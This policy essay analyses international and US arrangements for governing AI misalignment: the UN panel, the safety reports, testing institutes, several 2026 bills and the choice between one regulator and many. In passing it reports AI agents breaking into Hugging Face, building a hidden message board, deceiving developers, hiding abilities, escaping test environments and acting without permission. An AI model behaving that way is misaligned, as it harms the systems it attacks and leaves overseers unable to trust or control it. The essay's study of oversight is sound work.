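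The 2026 edition, published in February, concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that several concerns had been purely theoretical until the past year. "We can't be in total denial about those risks," he said. Where experts disagree, the report describes the range of opinion and does not try to settle on a probability.

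Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This was consistent with the report, which counts something as loss of control only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI was able to shut its agents down. But the February edition was by then out of date on what agents were doing. Bengio's team had already issued two shorter updates in late 2025 because they thought the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

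### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325 in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Two members are American and two are Chinese, but all serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa are co-chairs. The panel may not study military AI. UN News (2026) describes its role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

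The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in three months, with one meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel warned that the risk of losing control of agents grows significantly as they gain autonomy. It found that current oversight cannot reliably detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions. It also observed that institutions built to oversee static models and human-supervised software don't fit agents that can cause harm "without an identifiable human in the loop". This is close to premise 3 of the ownership argument, that misalignment can do harm without a wrongdoer, an enemy or a faulty product.

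The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. This rule probably helped the 40 members, who come from very different fields, finish quickly. It also means that readers cannot tell how many members had doubts about the passages on loss of control.

The panel can also publish shorter briefs. Its July report listed the environment, child safety and governance instruments as likely subjects, but after the Hugging Face attack the panel wrote about misalignment first, in a brief published about ten weeks later, on 21 September. It took up the subject without waiting for new instructions, which counts slightly against premise 1, although its mandate already covered AI risks in general.

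In a press release about the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. According to its summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations, but it reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might copy.

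The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI's situation for several days in July arguably met that definition, but it would not have met the one in the International AI Safety Report. It is surprising that the two projects use the term so differently, since Bengio helps to lead both.

Bengio's double role also makes agreement between the two bodies weaker evidence. In September, he told the UN Security Council that it faced an unprecedented threat (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Scientists are entitled to give such warnings, but governments that distrust the message may find it easier to dismiss the assessments as advocacy.

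Critics also say the panel lets companies off too lightly. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that the brief presents poor security and oversight as a technical mystery. Salvaggio (2026) objects in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the July report defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it.

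Tucker and colleagues somewhat overstate their criticism of the brief. The brief attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and deployment, as they themselves quote, and it discusses civil liability. But they are right that the framing matters. Officials who see the attack as a failure of alignment will probably turn to a testing institute, while those who see a careless company will turn to courts or the FTC. A panel can therefore influence which body handles the problem without recommending one.

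### The network of testing institutes

Government testers also cooperate directly. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China is not a member. A year later the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name.

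The institutes run the same tests on the same models and compare their results. In 2025, for example, they tested agents in several languages. If two institutes get different results, they can look for the cause in their methods, whereas a report can often only record that experts disagree. Some institutes also have access to models before release, which the UN panel does not have.

The network has no treaty, legal powers or independent voice, and its members appear not to have produced a joint assessment of loss of control. The UN panel lists the network among forums it calls "thematic, partial and ad hoc". Methods for assessing the risk are also immature. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, listed loss-of-control risk assessment as a research priority in July 2026.

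### Evidence, speed and disagreement

Scientists who assess misalignment depend on companies much more than climate scientists do, because climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide without an oil company's permission. The UN panel acknowledges that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. In its own brief, the panel drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an investigation by METR for which OpenAI had set the terms.

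One proposed remedy is secure testing facilities, where outsiders can examine a model closely but can't copy it. The Singapore institute also lists these as a research priority. Regulators that can demand records, such as the EU AI Office, could also give the UN panel anonymised findings. Incident reports would be especially valuable to an international body because, as the panel points out, no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

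Annual reports also go out of date quickly. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of about 3.3 to 8 between annual reports. The IPCC takes about seven years to produce each full set of reports. Even at the slower rate, the length would double 12 times in that period, growing by a factor of about 4,000.

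Short briefs help, but the first one came only after an attack. It might be better to publish a few agreed measurements every month, such as how often in tests the newest models copy themselves or attack targets without permission. The panel could then use its long reports to explain what the trends mean.

Disagreement about probability is harder to deal with. According to Tucker and colleagues, the UN brief notes that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible while others dismiss it, and concludes that no reliable estimate exists. That conclusion is honest, but it gives little help to a minister who has to choose between AI safety and flood defences.

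The panel's July report was more informative on economics. It cited a large survey of economists, AI researchers and skilled forecasters that gave a median forecast for AI's contribution to productivity and examined why the experts disagreed. A similar survey on misalignment could ask for separate probabilities that a system will develop dangerous goals, that it will be able to pursue them, and that safeguards will fail. It could also ask about specific events in the next two years, so that people can check which experts were right.

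An international scientific panel would need to publish the full spread of its experts' estimates. If half the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and half at 10%, the average is about 5%, which none of them believes. The spread would be useful because a government might reasonably pay for precautions if half the experts put the risk at 10%.

| Task | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | Network of institutes |
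|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Weakly: it collects mostly published evidence | Weakly: it reacts to incidents but has no right to hear of them | Partly: members test models, some before release |
| Assessing | Yes, but without a probability | Yes, but without a probability | Partly: it compares methods but gives no joint verdict |
| Preventing | No | No | No |
| Responding | No | No | No |
| Answering for the result | No: authors answer only for accuracy | No: members answer for the science, not for harm | No: each institute answers to its own government |

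### The calls of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which tried to go beyond assessment. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Assessors could learn of incidents sooner if the signatories share these alerts. But the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

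At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

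The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should use the UN panel's evidence to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify risks. *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which earned people's trust because governments held their makers to account.

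Guterres can propose a framework but cannot impose one, and reports of his speeches do not specify which body would provide the oversight. A year is also a very short time to negotiate a treaty. Among industry leaders, the heads of Nvidia and Meta would rather press ahead than slow down, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

### What an inspectorate would add

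An inspectorate could verify claims that an assessor has to take on trust. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that countries have not diverted material to weapons. They measure the material, install cameras and seals, and compare what they find with the country's declarations. The agency's board can report a country to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. An AI inspectorate could read a developer's logs, run its own tests and confirm that a dangerous prototype had been switched off.

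Inspectors can still miss undeclared activities. After the Gulf War in 1991, the IAEA learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site that the agency's inspectors visited regularly. An undeclared model on a company's servers would be easier to hide than a uranium plant. The large computing clusters needed for training are harder to hide, but the UN panel estimates that the United States and China have 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. An inspectorate would therefore achieve little without the consent of both countries.

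The IAEA's compulsory inspections are about weapons, whereas reactor safety remains a national responsibility. The agency's safety teams visit only when a country invites them. Misalignment is more like a reactor accident than the theft of uranium, so if governments copied the nuclear system closely, each country would still need its own body responsible for misalignment.

### Whether agreed science leads to national owners

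At the launch of the UN panel's report in July, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (quoted in Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026)). An agreed assessment makes it harder for a minister to say that the evidence is too weak to act on. The history of environmental policy suggests that such assessments sometimes help a government to take responsibility but are rarely enough on their own.

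In October 2018, the IPCC published a report on limiting global warming to 1.5°C. A week later, the British government asked its official climate advisers whether to set a stricter target, and in June 2019 Parliament adopted the goal of net zero emissions by 2050. But a 2008 law had already made a British minister responsible for meeting the national target. The United States received the same report and has twice left the Paris Agreement.

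Policy on the ozone layer was much more successful. An international assessment in the mid-1980s gave negotiators a shared account of the science, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals that destroy ozone. The treaty requires them to review its limits at least every four years using reports from expert panels. Governments soon moved from halving production of the main chemicals to ending it. A fund created under the treaty pays for ozone offices in more than 140 developing countries.

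The assessments set out what these offices needed to do, but the treaty and the money created them. The United States had also banned most aerosol sprays containing the chemicals in 1978, before the international assessment. Ozone was an easier problem, too, because a few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes. AI development is similarly concentrated, but nobody has a way to train a model that is certain to be aligned.

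Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations told Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, that a global conversation on governing AI is impossible without both the United States and China, but that trust between them is low and they need shared definitions. He expected them to cooperate only after a major incident. In the same interview, Graham Webster of Stanford University described "AI Safety in Parallel", an idea from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment in which each country reduces risks at home without first making a deal with the other.

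Rival governments can use the same assessor's evidence without trusting each other. The UN panel's first full report is due in 2027. If governments agree on the framework that Guterres wants, it could require each of them to name a body to respond to the panel's findings. This would be a much smaller concession for the United States and China than letting in foreign inspectors, and it would give every participating country at least the beginnings of a body responsible for AI misalignment.

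## One accountable owner or many sectoral ones

A government that agreed to make somebody responsible for misalignment would still have to decide how to divide the work. It could give all five tasks to one regulator, leave them with the bodies that already oversee hospitals, banks and power companies, or keep the work divided and appoint someone to coordinate it.

### Three designs

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is an example of a single regulator, because it performs all five tasks for reactor accidents. The EU AI Office is the closest equivalent for AI.

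Britain relies on sectoral regulators. In a March 2023 white paper, the government decided against creating an AI regulator and asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, in their own fields. The medicines regulator therefore deals with AI in medical devices, and the Financial Conduct Authority deals with AI in banks. The principles have no legal force of their own, and no regulator is responsible for supervising the companies that train the most powerful models.

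The Super Intelligence Force in Washington coordinates its members' agencies, which keep their own powers, and its leaders divide the work. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the companies' September commitments, while Emil Michael of the Pentagon is building a system for companies to report incidents. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

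Responsibilities in Washington were hard to follow before the force existed. In an August 2026 letter, several senators asked the administration which agencies and officials were responsible for evaluating the risks of models and deciding on their release. They asked about the roles of the Commerce Department, its testing centre, the NSA and CISA, among others (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

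### The case for one owner

The most obvious advantage of a single owner is that everyone knows who is accountable. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, examined how New Zealand deals with extreme risks, including unaligned AI, and found that nobody is accountable for overseeing many of the threats that cut across departments. They think assigning such risks to individual departments will never be enough, because departments are busy with daily operations and tend to believe that their own risks matter most. They want a central body that is independent of politics and publishes its assessments. They argue mostly from how departments behave, and do not compare countries with and without such a body.

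A single owner can also bring scarce experts together. The British government gave £100 million to the taskforce that became AISI, then in February 2024 announced £10 million to help its regulators build expertise in AI. Split equally among a dozen regulators, the £10 million would come to less than £1 million each, which would not pay for many people who can test an advanced model.

The third advantage is timing. A sectoral regulator encounters a model when an organisation it oversees, such as a hospital or a bank, starts using it. A model that sabotages its replacement inside the developer's offices has not reached any sector yet. Even after release, each regulator may see only a small part of the problem. If agents built on one model start to falsify records in hospitals, banks and housing offices, each regulator might blame its few cases on a badly run organisation. Someone who saw all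 the cases would be more likely to suspect the model.

### The case for many

Sectoral regulators know what is normal in their sector. If a hospital's agent cancels the referrals of patients who are slow to reply, an AI specialist might not find this strange, because hospitals do remove people from waiting lists when they have recovered or moved away. A health inspector would know how many cancellations to expect. Financial and energy regulators would have the same advantage in judging agents that approve loans or schedule power line repairs.

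This advantage exists only where there is a regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, pointed out in 2023 that large parts of the economy, such as recruitment, have no regulator, or only a partial one, to apply the government's principles.

Having many bodies also protects against one of them failing or giving in to political pressure. The American testing centre stopped publishing its research in 2026, but state attorneys general kept investigating OpenAI. Under a draft bill of June 2026, state attorneys general could choose to receive companies' confidential reports and would share the power to enforce the law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) explains that this is meant to keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure".

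Companies can exploit such a system if they can choose their regulator. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form and so came under a different federal banking regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the office. AI developers can't switch regulators as easily, but they could describe the same product as a medical tool or an office assistant, depending on whose rules they preferred.

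### When three bodies are safer than one

Suppose a new model shows signs of a hidden aim, and each of three regulators has a 50% chance of missing them. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 12.5% chance that all three miss the signs (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). A single owner with more money and better staff might miss them 30% of the time, in which case the three weaker regulators would be safer.

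Now suppose that all three regulators learn about the model only from the same report by its developer. They all notice the signs if the report describes them and all miss them otherwise. The chance that everyone misses the signs is then 50%, so the single owner is safer.

Most real cases would fall somewhere between these extremes. Let *d* be the chance that the report omits the signs, so that nobody who relies on it can notice them. Let *m* be the chance that a regulator overlooks signs that the report does describe. Each regulator still misses the signs half the time overall, so:

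*d* + (1 − *d*)*m* = 0.5

The chance that all three miss them is *d* + (1 − *d*)*m*³.

| Chance that the report omits the signs | Chance that all three regulators miss them |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 24% |
| 30% | 32% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% |

The single owner becomes the better choice once the developer's report omits the signs more than about 28% of the time. But the owner's 30% miss rate assumes it can find what the developer left out. If it relied on the same report, it would miss the signs at least as often as the report omitted them, however good its staff were. An owner that can test models and read a company's logs is therefore much more useful than one that cannot.

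A developer's report about misalignment probably has a high chance of leaving something out. When OpenAI's systems failed on 4 July 2026, the people leading its response did not know that agents had built a message board, so even an honest report written that week would have omitted it. If a model deceived its developer, the developer's report would also mislead its readers.

The calculation so far covers only noticing a problem, but the body that notices it also has to reach someone who can act. At least one of three independent regulators would notice the signs 87.5% of the time. If a fifth of those warnings got lost on the way, a warning would get through only 70% of the time, which is no better than with the single owner. In January 2000, for example, the CIA knew that two suspected al-Qaeda members had met others in Malaysia and that one had an American visa. It did not put them on a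 watchlist until August 2001, when both were already in the United States, and they helped hijack a plane on September 11.

Regulators may also become less careful when they know that others are checking. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this point in 2004 about guards at nuclear sites, and it resembles the volunteer's dilemma. Having several regulators also produces more false alarms. If three regulators each independently flag one in ten safe models as unsafe, about 27% of safe models will be flagged at least once.

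Several bodies are the better choice if each has its own way of learning about the problem and its warnings reach someone with the power to act. This seems achievable for misalignment in everyday use, because patients complain to one body and bank customers to another. The case for a single owner is strongest for misalignment inside a developer, where this is much less realistic because one company holds nearly all the evidence and few outsiders could interpret it.

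### What reorganisations have achieved

The US Department of Homeland Security illustrates the risks of a very large merger. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress combined all or part of 22 agencies, with about 170,000 employees, into a department that opened in 2003. The merger did not include the FBI or the CIA, although their failure to share information was one of the main reasons for reform. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the merger on its list of high-risk programmes in 2003.

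FEMA, the emergency agency, went from being independent to being a small part of a department preoccupied with terrorism, and it lost some of its preparedness work. In August 2005, Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,000 people, and congressional investigators severely criticised FEMA's and the department's response. Congress returned the preparedness work to FEMA the next year. FEMA had weaknesses before the merger, and state and city officials also made serious mistakes, so the reorganisation explains only part of the failure. But the failure fits Wilson's account of agencies, in which a task far from a department's main mission is likely to suffer.

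The UK Covid-19 Inquiry studied a system that already assigned each type of emergency to a lead department. The health department led on pandemics, but Covid-19 also closed schools, courts and borders, and no health minister could make the rest of government prepare for that. In its first report, in July 2024, the inquiry recommended abolishing the lead-department model for "whole-system" emergencies, which affect many parts of society at once. It wanted the Cabinet Office to lead on these emergencies and check other departments' preparations. It also wanted an independent statutory body to advise on them, and fewer committees.

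This finding is a reason not to give responsibility for misalignment to a department with a narrow remit, but it still allows for an accountable owner. A serious loss of control over AI could disrupt hospitals, banks and transport at the same time, so it would be a whole-system emergency in the inquiry's sense.

The legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi are more favourable to shared responsibility. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), they argue that Congress often gives related powers to several agencies, and that merging those agencies is not always possible or desirable because mergers are politically difficult and create new boundaries elsewhere. They recommend tools such as duties to consult, formal agreements between agencies and jointly written rules.

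One of their main examples is a set of car standards from 2010. The Environmental Protection Agency regulates greenhouse gases from cars, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates fuel economy. Both aims require much the same engineering, so the agencies wrote their rules together, and carmakers could meet both sets of rules with one fleet. However, each agency already had strong legal powers, and the White House wanted a deal. American bodies that work on AI could sign similar agreements, but most have little power over developers, so they would have little to combine.

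### A single regulator that missed the danger

Britain's Financial Services Authority had many of the advantages that supporters of a single AI regulator hope for. The government announced it in 1997 and merged nine financial regulators into it. It had statutory powers, specialist staff and responsibility for supervising individual banks.

One of these banks was Northern Rock, which relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets to fund its mortgages. When those markets froze in 2007, the bank needed emergency help from the Bank of England, and customers queued to withdraw their savings. In March 2008, the authority's internal auditors found that its supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers hard enough about the weakness of this business model. Adair Turner, who became the authority's chairman later that year, said politicians had wanted it to regulate lightly.

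Having a clear owner made it easier to find out what had gone wrong, but it did not prevent the failure, partly because the owner shared the assumptions of the companies it supervised and the ministers above it. Responsibility for the wider emergency was less clear because the authority shared it with the Treasury and the Bank of England, and a parliamentary committee criticised all three for lacking clear leadership. In 2013, the government replaced the authority with two regulators, one for the soundness of banks and one for how financial companies treat their customers. A country that creates one AI regulator may also need to divide it later.

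### Where Congress has looked for an owner

In April 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues published a framework for reducing extreme AI risks. It suggested giving oversight of the most powerful models to the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a new coordinating body made up of several agencies. The senators were worried about models that help someone make biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. This is mainly misuse, so a model that sabotaged its developer's safety tests would not have been an obvious concern for whichever body was chosen.

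By December 2024, the senators had settled on the Commerce Department. They and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced a U.S. Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, that would have created an office there, but Congress did not pass it.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed in September 2025, would require developers to submit models above a certain size to an Energy Department testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department has powerful computers and long experience with secret and dangerous technology. The bill clearly covers misalignment, since its definition of loss of control, reproduced by Stix and colleagues, includes a system that changes its own safety constraints without permission or resists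 being shut down. The programme would mainly assess models. It could also help prevent harm by keeping untested models off the market, but it would do less to respond to incidents.

Two bills from 2026 suggest other owners. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This would fill part of the gap in responding, although a kill switch may not work on copies on other people's computers. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill goes furthest towards a single owner. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department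 of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

Within about two years, members of Congress had proposed giving responsibility to Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security or a new department. They did not agree on an owner, but they were not all leaving the problem to each other, which is what Buzbee's account would predict of regulators.

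### The FRONTIER Act

By early December 2026, the three most serious proposals, none of which had become law, all favoured the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator there, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and license private organisations to judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are good enough. Developers would also have to hire auditors to check that they follow their frameworks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced this first version of the bill in July.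 Trahan has since revised it, so far without Obernolte's formal support.

The July text covers misalignment in two ways. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which include any loss of control of a model. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. Most of the kinds in California's law do require it. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have been reportable under the July text, although the text does not define "loss of control".

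Much misalignment would still fall outside the bill. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Agents that slightly falsified hospital figures for years might never cause such an incident. The bill also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The Under Secretary could raise this number but not lower it, even if much smaller models learned to copy themselves across the internet.

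Supporters see the reliance on private verifiers as a strength. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress’s best* argues that this approach uses specialists' greater capacity, while the Commerce Department steps in only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the department could then order a company to suspend or restrict a model, even one that only its employees use. The July text gives few details about the office that would do this work. A regulator with few experts would struggle to tell a good verifier from a bad one, or to recognise an imminent catastrophe.

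The revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three, according to Hashim and colleagues, and sets no binding federal safety standards. Many campaigners think governments should write such standards. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other groups asked Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding rules.

### The MONITOR Act

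Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and private verifiers would do much of the testing. Misalignment was one of his motives. In September, he had warned in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents".

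Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after the administration approved in July. A statutory licence would at least give companies known criteria and a decision they could challenge in court.

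Licensing is good at preventing harm from models a company wants to sell, but weaker against misalignment during development. A developer could train and test a prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face without needing approval.

### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, comes closest to making a government body responsible for misalignment. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before employees or customers used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This wording is very close to the definition of misalignment and covers much more than the hacking addressed by the AI Agent Accountability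 Act.

The draft would let the testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research. No other body considered so far clearly has this power, which would be directly relevant to the fear that a misaligned model will help build its successor.

Rep. Sara Jacobs has said that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists compulsory incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

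Evaluators inside OpenAI might have heard about the agents' message board on 27 June, and they would have had less reason than the company's staff to want the test finished. But evaluators who spend years in a company's offices can start to think like its employees, so the regulator would probably need to move them between companies.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in its remit | Yes, if it involves loss of control, deceiving the developer or a possible catastrophe | Probably, for models that a developer wants to release | Yes, including unintended harm to third parties |
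| Noticing | Partly: incident reports and private auditors | Partly: private verifiers | Yes: incident reports and evaluators inside companies |
| Assessing | Partly: licensed private verifiers | Partly: private verifiers | Yes: government tests |
| Preventing | Partly: can block models, but sets no binding safety standards | Mostly: licences for release | Yes: standards, penalties and limits on growth |
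| Responding | Partly: can order a company to suspend a model | Partly: can block a dangerous model | Partly: can halt a model in an emergency |
| Answering for the result | Partly: Commerce officials answer to Congress | Partly: the same | Partly: the same |

None of these bills would give the regulator a team to pursue an AI agent across other people's networks, so CISA and the FBI would still have to do that. The July version of FRONTIER also lets the Commerce Secretary appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, which gives Congress less influence over the person it would want to question after a disaster.

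The Commerce Department is a convenient place for an AI regulator because it already contains the testing centre and the bureau that controls exports. But its main mission is to help American business, and a regulator there might come under pressure not to hold back a leading industry. A specialist agency can keep its own mission inside the department, as the National Weather Service does. A new AI regulator would be more likely to do the same if it had a protected budget and a director whom the Secretary could not easily dismiss.

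Time may be a bigger problem, because most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power would start almost immediately. At the rate of progress the UN panel cites, AI would be able to complete software tasks 6 to 23 times as long by the end of that period.

The bills' prospects are uncertain. SAFE AI has one Republican backer, Maloy. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may help, but President Trump opposes federal AI legislation and could veto any of the bills.

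### One coordinator over several bodies

Congress could also leave each task with the body best suited to it and hold one official accountable for the overall result. A testing institute would examine models, and a regulator would set and enforce the rules. CISA would lead the response to AI agents that break into other networks, while FEMA would look after the public. The accountable official would make sure warnings reached someone who could act on them, settle disputes between agencies and explain any failure to Congress. This design keeps separate sources of information, which the redundancy calculation supports, while giving the public one official to hold responsible.

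The American government used such a coordinator for the year 2000 computer problem. Many older programs stored years as two digits and might have failed when 1999 became 2000. In February 1998, President Clinton put John Koskinen in charge of a council that brought together the main federal agencies. Each agency repaired its own systems, and a congressional subcommittee published grades for their progress. There were few serious failures, but how much credit Koskinen deserves is unclear, because some countries that prepared much less also had few problems. Misalignment also differs from the year 2000 problem, which had a fixed deadline and a fault that engineers knew how to repair.

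The Super Intelligence Force has shown that a coordinator can quickly get companies to agree to deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies promised in December to hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. They are supposed to have minimum standards for those controls by the end of January 2027. But the promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

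Vinh Nguyen expects the force to let the companies form a self-regulatory organisation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he compares this organisation to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers and which Clayton oversaw when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen warns that nobody will trust six AI companies to define safety and judge themselves by their own definition, so he suggests adding members from hospitals, banks and public-interest groups. The commission has legal power over the stockbrokers' organisation and can reject its rules, but the Super Intelligence Force has no similar power over AI companies.

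A coordinator may have to answer for agencies without controlling them. Congress created Clayton's post, director of national intelligence, in 2004 to make the intelligence agencies work together, but the Pentagon kept much of its control over its own intelligence agencies. A law could give an AI coordinator the right to see every agency's evidence, review its AI budget and overrule it in a dispute. But the more of these powers the coordinator has, the more he or she resembles a single owner, and the more the agencies will resist the arrangement.

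Agencies might also do less once a coordinator is in charge, and the agencies and the coordinator could then blame each other. A list of who performs each task would help if Congress published it and checked it regularly. Consultation is also slow, and an AI agent whose copies double every three days would keep multiplying while agencies consulted. The lead body would need permission to act first and inform the others afterwards.

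A coordinator who works for the president also depends on the president's support. The White House could tell the coordinator to stay quiet, and a new president could abolish the post. Both would be harder if Congress created the post, with a fixed term and a duty to publish reports.

But a coordinator can't supply powers that none of the agencies has. Probably no federal body could have ordered OpenAI to stop its test on 27 June 2026, so even an excellent coordinator who heard about the message board that day might have had no agency to call on. The United States would probably need something like the SAFE AI Act first. A coordinator could achieve more in the EU, where the AI Office has powers over developers and national response teams can defend networks, but where nobody yet leads both in an emergency.
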